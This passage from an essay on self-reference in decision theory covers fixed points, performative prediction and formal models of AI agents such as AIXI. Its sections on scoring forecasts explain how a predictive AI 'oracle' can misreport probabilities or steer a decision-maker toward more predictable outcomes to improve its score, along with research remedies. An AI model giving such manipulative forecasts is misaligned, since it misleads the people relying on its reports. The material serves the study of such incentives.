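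Ann can reach a stable state if her opinion can be a set of credences instead of a single number. If the set contains 0 and 1, revising 0 gives 1 and revising 1 gives 0, so the set stays the same. Campbell-Moore develops theories of this kind. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) gives a related account in which Ann should suspend judgment about L, which Bowen represents by imprecise credences. But a new sentence that refers to suspended judgment itself can recreate the problem, and Bowen then has to allow that it may be indeterminate which attitude Ann has. The question is still open, and the University of Bristol lists an April 2026 chapter by Campbell-Moore on epistemic dilemmas and "undermining scenarios".

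### Keeping the choice out of the reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a decision with the structure of the liar paradox and proposes excluding that structure from an agent's reasoning. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. A trustworthy Mr. Z offers him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, but if it earned the bonus, it would be rational, and so it wouldn't earn the bonus. The same is true of taking both. Gaifman advises ignoring the offer and taking the $20. Someone who takes one box on a whim may well get the bonus, but nobody can get it by reasoning.

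The general principle is that an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option and its effects, but may not essentially refer to her choosing it. Gaifman makes an exception for signals to other people. For example, an agent may go to the airport to meet a friend just so that the friend will know the agent chose to come.

In a more realistic case, Clive has asked Eve for a loan. By her own estimates, lending him the money has an expected value of 8.9, against 0 for refusing. Cassandra, who is very good at predicting people, gives probabilities that make lending worth −3.3. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2, so lending is worth −0.86 and she should refuse. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money. If Eve refuses, Cassandra will have been wrong and her weight will fall to 0.7, which makes lending worth 0.36 and so better than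 refusing. If Eve lends, Cassandra will have been right and her weight will rise above 0.8, which makes refusing better again.

According to Gaifman, Eve can't rely on Cassandra's expertise as a reason for her choice and also use that choice to test the expertise. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse. In the opposite case, a prophet called Jonah advises Eve and adds that she will follow his advice. Following it would improve his record, which seems to strengthen the case for following it, but Gaifman thinks she should ignore that too.

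Levi's and Spohn's ban on using act probabilities in deliberation follows from this principle, since an estimate of how likely Eve is to lend refers to her choosing. The principle works well in her case because her choice affects only what the record shows, not how good a judge Cassandra is. But it doesn't help Bob, because his confidence does affect his chance of getting across, and he would leave out a relevant fact if he ignored it.

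### Why continuity guarantees a consistent credence

Let f(c) be the probability that an event has if the agent's credence in it is c. A credence is a fixed point if f(c) = c, meaning that it is still correct after we account for its own effect. In Alice's original case, f(c) = 1 − c, so the only fixed point is 1/2. In Bob's case, f(c) = c, so every credence is a fixed point. For L, f(c) is 1 when c is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so there is no fixed point.

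L has no fixed point because its function jumps. A continuous f must have one. The difference f(c) − c is at least 0 at c = 0, since f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 at c = 1, since f(1) is at most 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 at some c from 0 to 1, and there f(c) = c. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to credences in many propositions at once.

Suppose we replace the jump in L with a steep slope, so that f falls from 1 to 0 as Ann's credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then f has a fixed point at 0.5. The slope may describe a real agent better than the jump did, because people don't know their own credences exactly, and neither does anyone who reacts to them.

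*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an everyday version, in which someone asks you how likely it is that at ten tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes how an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements handles a similar sentence, which says that the algorithm's future probability for it will be below 0.5. The sentence is false if that future probability is exactly 0.5, so the algorithm gives it a very low probability conditional on that exact value. Conditional only on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, the algorithm gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. The algorithm can generally trust its future probabilities without having to trust them at the exact point where the paradox arises.

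Continuity doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money.

| Published probability | Resulting probability of a run |
|---|---|
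| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

The newspaper will be exactly right whether it publishes 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so studying the bank more closely won't help it choose between them.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), an idea from Scott Garrabrant, lets an agent choose among fixed points. She starts with a function like f, which describes what would happen if she had various credences. She must settle on a fixed point, and if there are several, she picks the one with the highest expected utility. If her credences have no influence on the world, f has the same value whatever she believes, so she has no choice to make. Under FixDT, a newspaper that wants to prevent bank runs would publish 0.1, and Bob would leap, certain that he will make it.

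A more ambitious version of the theory treats all action this way. Suppose the probability that a robot's motor turns on always equals the robot's credence that it will. Every credence about the motor is then a fixed point, and the robot decides what the motor does by choosing one. Or suppose Ann will either hike or garden, and her probability of hiking equals her credence, p, that she will hike. If hiking is worth 10 to her and gardening 8, her expected utility is 10p + 8(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so she becomes certain that she will hike and therefore does.

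In FixDT, an agent has only beliefs, and her acts are the events that respond to them. Levi thought that an agent cannot predict her own choice while deliberating, but in FixDT deliberating about an act is settling on a prediction of it. Jeffrey left open which facts are up to the agent, and FixDT also offers an answer to that question.

Requiring a fixed point rules out wishful thinking. The child Emily sees in front of her is there whatever she believes, so certainty that it is there is the only fixed point, and under FixDT she should believe it. FixDT also gives a sensible answer for Friedrich, whose certainty of a terrible day would make the day terrible. Credences of 0.4 and 1 are both fixed points for him, and he would choose 0.4 because he prefers good days. This is the right credence, but he would hold it partly because he likes its consequences, which in Hieronymi's terms is an extrinsic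 reason. A defender can reply that he isn't overruling any evidence, since the evidence doesn't favour either fixed point once he accounts for how his credence affects the day.

Even if a credence that isn't a fixed point would have good effects, there is also a reason not to let the agent pick it. If she chooses a credence c because the resulting probability would be f(c), she is already relying on f(c) as her real opinion. Her choice then assumes that the world will respond to c while she acts on f(c).

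Action may not always follow from belief in the way the theory requires. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short informal essay with a similar view, treats weakness of will as a failure to predict oneself. A reader objected that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. Someone who correctly predicts that she will stay in bed has found a fixed point, but she may not be able to reach the one at which she gets up.

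### Fixed points an agent can't learn

The robot would also have to learn which events respond to its beliefs. Suppose its credence that its motor will turn on is p, and it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the true one, the motor turns on with probability p, and under the false one, with probability p/2. The average is 0.75p, which equals p only at p = 0, so the robot becomes certain that the motor will stay off, and it does. This outcome is certain under both hypotheses, so the robot never gets evidence against the false one and never finds out that it could have turned the motor on.

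An agent has a better prospect of learning fixed points that attract nearby credences. In the bank example, if a newspaper publishes 0.7, runs happen slightly more often than that, which supports hypotheses that would move its forecast up towards 0.9. If it publishes 0.5, runs happen slightly less often than that, and the evidence favours moving down towards 0.1. The fixed point at 0.6 therefore repels forecasts on both sides. The attracting fixed points may be terrible, though, and the best fixed point may be a repelling one.

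One repair is to have the motor shift the robot's credences towards better outcomes before acting on them, which makes good fixed points attracting. But the motor would then need information about which outcomes are better, and with that information it might as well make the decision itself. Another repair is to shift the credences themselves. For example, a news network might cut its forecasts of bank runs by 10% to discourage panic, but the forecasts would no longer be its honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could undo the cut.

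Some readers thought the problem was less serious than this suggests. One argued that attracting fixed points are enough, because an agent watching a device it controls and another that behaves like a fair coin can tell from the record which is which. Another pointed out that every learner misses opportunities it never tries. If a bizarre ritual would bring about utopia, nobody will find out unless someone performs it. This reader also suggested a way to search for repelling points: if the evidence pushes an agent's beliefs outwards at every edge of a region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can look for it there.

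The response was that a hypothesis gains no lasting advantage by keeping the agent at such a point, so its influence will fade. The reader answered that once the agent is at the point, any hypothesis on which it is not a fixed point makes a wrong prediction and loses credibility. This seems correct, but it helps only an agent who reaches the point. The robot with the motor never reaches it, because its mixed hypotheses have no fixed point except 0. It would have to try a credence it regards as mistaken, which FixDT forbids.

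### Scoring a forecast that affects the outcome

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem if a system's predictions influence what it predicts. One proposal for making powerful AI safer is to build an "oracle", which makes forecasts but doesn't act. Its designers would train it with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty, but the rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

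Suppose that when a system predicts an event with probability p, the event's actual probability becomes q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point, where p = q, is 0.4. The expected squared error of the prediction is q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

| Prediction | Resulting probability | Error from unpredictability | Error from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
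| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.1p, so a prediction of 0 scores best, even though the event then happens one time in five. By predicting 0 instead of 0.4, the system makes the event more predictable, which reduces its error by more than the false report adds. The same incentive led Emily to deny that the child was there, but she needed ten other propositions for the denial to improve her overall accuracy, while here one proposition is enough.

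Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a case in which that point is the only fixed point and some other report scores better. They also prove that if the influence of reports varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero. For example, under the Brier penalty, the expected error at a fixed point p changes at a rate of s(1 − 2p) as the report rises, where s is the slope of f. So unless s is zero or p is 1/2, moving the report slightly in one direction improves the score. In the table, s is 0.5 and p is 0.4, which gives the rate of 0.1. Alice's fixed point was 1/2, so her most accurate report was also an honest one.

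The strength of the influence limits the error. For a single event scored by the Brier penalty, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most the slope times the report's distance from 1/2. In the example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated predictions with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated patterns of influence. They could solve 948 of these in the time allowed. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy cases, but the errors are large enough to matter to someone relying on the forecast.

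If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the system's influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as accurate as she likes. But accuracy then matters much more at some probabilities than at others. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct to keep the error within 0.01 at a slope of 0.5 makes accuracy near 2/3 matter about 360 times as much as near 1/2. They prove that any rule that works must be similarly uneven. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favors the highest or the lowest, whichever scores better, and this may not be the one people want. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

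The alternative is to stop rewarding the system for its influence. At each step, it could take the probability produced by its last report as given and report that. Konek and Levinstein recommended evaluating beliefs in this way. In the example, the reports would go from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this type lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close to a fixed point if each trader is small. The method works in this example, but for L the reports would alternate endlessly.

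Under this method, the fixed point depends on where training starts, and nobody picks it. In the bank example, a system that starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than having a system choose fixed points to suit a goal. But the depositors' savings would also depend on the starting point, so the designers would still have a reason to choose it carefully.

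### Competing predictors

Another approach is to ask for a separate prediction for each action people might take in response. If a forecast affects the outcome only through that action, a forecast that assumes a particular action can't affect the outcome any further. But the system can still influence which action people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a certain result, which has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports honestly, she chooses A and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says that A has only a 0.2 chance of success, she chooses B, which is more predictable, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

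Hudson solves this by using two or more predictors and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's own. A predictor then gains no advantage by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises everyone's score equally. Suppose there are two predictors and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both understate A, she chooses B, and each scores 0. But if one told the truth about A, she would choose A, and the honest predictor would beat the other by 0.22 on average, so the joint lie isn't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes her best action and the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

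The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The basic result also gives them no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although Hudson shows that some randomness in the choice can create one. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough, because if a professor asks only which restaurant to go to, the predictor can still influence what she orders. Detailed lists can be very long, but Hudson shows that she can find the best action by repeatedly halving the list. It is harder to see how to apply the method to the newspaper, because thousands of depositors respond to its forecast, rather than one decision-maker who can commit to a rule.

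Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Under an ordinary score, the models became better at predicting the outcomes of the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The reduction was fastest when the competing predictions came from two slightly different versions of the same model, and this worked better than simply removing the reward for influence. Those versions could disagree about the probabilities, which suggests that the method may tolerate some departure from the assumption of shared knowledge. Hudson proposes studying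 more complex environments and predictors with different information next.

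## How models of artificial agents draw the line

Anyone who programs an agent has to decide which facts the program takes as given and which it chooses, including facts about its own memory and calculations. Researchers in artificial intelligence have variously treated an agent's beliefs and intentions as part of the state, as options, or as outside the model.

### Planning on a belief

In a standard example that Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra developed in the 1990s, a robot faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The robot scores 10 for opening the reward's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which scores −1, and 85% of the time it hears a growl from the tiger's side.

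The robot never observes where the tiger is, so it has to plan using its belief about the tiger's location. After two growls from the left, its credence that the tiger is on the left is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97.

| Growls from the left, with none from the right | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
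| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

If the robot hears a growl from the left and then one from the right, its credence returns to 0.5, and it can plan as if it had heard nothing. Its next belief depends only on its present belief, what it does and what it hears. A problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process, can therefore be turned into an ordinary problem whose states are beliefs.

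Listening doesn't move the tiger, so its value comes entirely from its effect on the robot's belief. But the robot can't choose which way its belief moves. Starting from 0.5, the belief is equally likely to move to 0.85 or 0.15, so the average is still 0.5. Pascal's reader, by contrast, goes to mass because he expects it to raise his credence in God. The robot's belief also doesn't affect where the tiger is, so the robot doesn't face Bob's problem at the chasm.

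### Computations as acts

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), treated a program's own computations as acts. A computation changes the program's internal state, and its only direct effect on the outside world is that time passes. A computation is valuable if it leads the program to choose a better action afterwards.

Suppose a chess program rates move A at 10 and move B at 8. Analysing B further has a 25% chance of raising its rating to 14 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 6. The program will switch to B only if B's rating rises to 14, which is 4 more than A's, so the analysis is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. The program should do the analysis if using the time would lose it less than that. If the analysis could only change B's rating to 7 or 9, it would be worth nothing, because the program would play A either way.

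To make this calculation, the program has to assign a probability of 25% to its playing B. Levi could accept that, because the program is now choosing only whether to analyse and will choose its move later. The ordinary rule of expected utility applies here to the process of deliberating, which Spohn wanted to leave to another theory. Working out the value of a computation also takes time, which threatens a regress. Russell and Wefald stop the regress with approximations, such as assuming that the program will act straight after its next computation.

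### Intentions that prune the options

Bratman's view that intentions limit what a person later considers has influenced the design of software agents. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, put this view into a formal logic of beliefs, goals and intentions. Each possible world in their logic is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and its branches represent the agent's choices. The agent's attitudes are relations between worlds, linking its present situation to the worlds it thinks possible, those it wants to bring about and those it is committed to.

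Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for his seat again, stand for the Senate or retire, and he can commission a poll before deciding. He is sure to keep his House seat if he stands for it, and keeping it is worth 200. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 and losing that race is worth 100. If his chance of winning is p, standing for the Senate is worth 100 + 200p, so he should do it if p is above 1/2. The poll can help him only if some result would move p from one side of 1/2 to the other.

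Retirement is a branch in the worlds Phil believes possible but not in his goal worlds, so he never calculates its value. Deliberation then removes all but the best branches, and the trees that remain are his intentions. Under the conditions Rao and Georgeff impose, he can intend only what he believes is open to him. This matches one of Hedden's constraints on options, but their conditions don't require that he actually be able to do what he intends.

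This logic represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds and its choices as branches within each world. Herrmann's version of Jeffrey's theory has no such branches, because each world settles what Ann does. Rao and Georgeff also require every world Phil considers possible to contain the same probabilities, so he is never unsure of his own credences. Given Caie's argument about self-referential sentences, this assumption has unwelcome consequences.

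### Written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it reasons in writing before it answers, each token is an action when the model produces it. The token then becomes part of the state, because it joins the text from which the model produces the next token.

Developers who train such a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that led to reward, can count either the whole response or each token as an action. If the only reward is for the final answer and is not reduced for delay, the two descriptions set the same goal, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But they suggest different ways of assigning credit. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. A good first step raises its chance to 80%, and a slip in the next line lowers it to 10%. If each step is credited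 separately, the first gets +0.3 and the second −0.7. If the whole response counts as one action, training on a wrong answer makes both the good step and the slip less likely, and it takes many more attempts to tell their effects apart. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with a method that gives every token in a response the same credit.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) models an agent that has a thought state as well as an environment state. At each step, the agent takes either a thought action, which leaves the environment and the rewards unchanged, or an environment action. If later rewards count for less, an optimal policy never thinks, because it already takes the best action in every situation and thinking would only delay the reward. Thinking can help only an agent whose policy can still improve.

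Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.95. A model that is right 50% of the time when it answers immediately gets 0.5 on average. If thinking for one step raises its accuracy to 80%, it gets 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average, so training will encourage it to think. If the model later becomes 80% accurate without thinking, thinking for a step is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy above about 84%.

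The paper also assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think only to delay a loss. At the same discount, delaying a loss of 1 by 20 thoughts would reduce it to about 0.36. The discount and the sign of the rewards can therefore affect how long an agent thinks, whether or not thinking improves its answer. The paper's model also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, which fits answering an exam question better than driving in traffic.

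### An ideal agent outside its environment

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, typically 2⁻ᴷ for an environment whose shortest program is K bits long. It then works out the best plan for its whole future and takes the first step.

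AIXI predicts its percepts (observations and rewards) given its actions. It takes its actions as inputs and doesn't predict them, and only percepts change the weights it gives to its hypotheses about the environment. It therefore has no credences about its own acts, as Levi recommended. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

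This leaves AIXI unable to learn that its environment can interfere with it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It treats all its future acts as options it has now, as possibilists do when they tell Professor Procrastinate to accept the review.

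Another difficulty arises when the environment contains other agents. A Bayesian's predictions come to match the truth if she gave the truth some positive weight at the start, a condition known as having a grain of truth. AIXI doesn't meet this condition in a world with a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on the list it considers. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's list doesn't help, because the longer list changes the first agent's best policy, which may not be on the second agent's list, and so on. The lists have to form a fixed point, where each one includes the best policy that the other agent derives from its own list.

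One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program might query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random in such borderline cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Agents that use such an oracle can include each other among their hypotheses.

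### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that learns about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps one weighted mixture of possible environments and another of possible policies it might be following. At each step it takes

the action a with the highest Q(a), where Q(a) is the expected reward from doing a now and then acting as its self-model predicts.

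AIXI chooses an action by assuming it will act optimally later, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will actually do later, which makes it the actualist of the two. Each of Self-AIXI's choices improves slightly on the behaviour it had predicted, and its self-model learns to expect further improvements.

The main theorem is that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. In every environment Self-AIXI considers, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best attainable value shrinks to zero over time, with both values calculated from its own beliefs about the environment. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

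The theorem needs two assumptions. First, Self-AIXI's actual policy must be among those it considers possible. Catt and colleagues left how to meet this assumption for later work, and reflective oracles have since made it possible. Second, Self-AIXI must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its behaviour can't be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in some exotic cases.

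Wyeth's essay gives an example of how an agent that predicts its own choices can fail. The agent is on an island and would like to swim to another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning −100, an agent that is 90% confident it would swim values jumping in at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it stays. It would need to be more than about 95% confident to jump, but it never gets evidence that it would swim because it never enters the water. The robot that became certain its motor would stay off failed in the same way.

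*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of steps that such an agent plans ahead, there is a computable environment and a way of measuring program length for which it never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even if those beliefs have a grain of truth. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would still do nearly as well as possible, but has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

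An agent that planned the whole swim would jump, but the same way of planning sends the robot back into the radioactive room. Portmore's test would separate the two cases, since a decision now to swim would last and a decision to behave well in the room would not. The agent still has to find out which case it is in. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that directly predicts the reward that will follow each action, without modelling its environment, and occasionally acts at random. Random actions would eventually get it into the water, but they could also cause it to drown. This agent also faces the grain-of-truth problem.

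### Worlds that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version, joint AIXI, that treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that would generate the whole sequence. An action then counts as evidence for the programs that predicted it, so taking an action changes what the agent expects to happen next. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory.

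The main negative result about joint AIXI uses a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some endless sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards so far approaches zero, while the probability AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive level. But any such sequence must be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions. The problem can also be partly repaired. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

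Meulemans and colleagues go further with what they call an embedded Bayesian agent, which has beliefs about whole universes, each combining a policy for the agent with an environment. The agent updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts. Its beliefs must give every available action a probability above zero, so if it has more than one action available, it gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, as Rabinowicz's weak thesis requires. If the agent's beliefs give positive weight to the universe it is actually in, its predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth with probability 1.

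Suppose such an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Bonanno's payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Let s be its credence that the other player is an exact copy of it. A player that isn't a copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The agent also initially considers itself equally likely to do either, whichever kind of opponent it has. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1 + s and defecting 2 − s, so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/2.

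Meulemans and colleagues prefer evidential reasoning partly because they think nothing outside the universe intervenes on the agent's choice. They also chose it because it makes cooperation possible and because current AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. These are good reasons to let the agent's behaviour inform its predictions. But a causal theorist could accept the same universes and update only on percepts when comparing actions, an approach Meulemans and colleagues also describe. Including the agent's actions in the universe, as Aumann included the players' acts in his states, therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should reason evidentially or causally.

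They do argue that s shouldn't be negligible, because a preference for short programs favours a universe in which two agents share code over one in which the agents are equally complicated but unrelated. They prove that every prior of this kind links the agent's policy to its environment. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs nevertheless agree up to a constant factor. If so, an agent that starts with separate beliefs can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't. The agent's starting beliefs would then matter most early on, and for actions it never takes.

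Joint beliefs can make the swimmer's problem worse. For any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. An agent with these beliefs takes any departure from the policy as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs and never learns whether it was right.

No computer could run these agents exactly, and a neural network that imitated them would probably lack a grain of truth. Their agreement about each other also depends on all of them using the same oracle, in which the fixed point is already chosen. How an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure remains an open question.

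Meulemans and colleagues also suggest that an agent's uncertainty about its own policy gives it a kind of free will, since several actions are possible as far as it knows. They compare this to List's account, but List's teetotaller has alternatives that don't depend on ignorance.

### More than one boundary

These models all fix the boundary between agent and environment at the start. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a way to compare different boundaries in the same world. A Cartesian frame is a decision table made up of a set A of acts, a set E of environment states, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state.

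Two such frames can describe Bob's jump. Suppose his confidence is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the threshold he needs to meet lies in one of the three ranges used earlier.

| | Bob's acts | States of the environment | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is given | Leap or stay (2) | Each confidence with each range (6) | 12 |
| Confidence is chosen | Each confidence with leap or stay (4) | Each range (3) | 12 |

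Both frames contain the same 12 worlds and differ only in how they arrange them into rows and columns. The theory relates frames by morphisms. A morphism matches each act in the first frame to an act in the second, and each state in the second to a state in the first, so that corresponding pairs produce the same world. Each level of confidence gives a morphism from Bob's first frame to his second. With confidence at 0.9, for example, "leap" in the first frame corresponds to "leap with confidence 0.9" in the second, and each range in the second corresponds to that range together with a confidence of 0.9 in the first. No morphism runs the other way, because Bob can do things in the second frame that he can't do in the first.

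Garrabrant and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe agents that are parts of other agents, such as a sales department within a company. They also use it to describe an agent who has committed herself, and so has fewer acts than before, as a subagent of her earlier self. Ann would become such a subagent if she let the billionaire strap her to Gauthier's couch for the night.

The theory assumes that an agent can freely choose any act in A, so it provides no test of which frame is right for Bob. Herrmann later tried to supply one by proposing that an agent controls whatever becomes more probable when news makes it more desirable.
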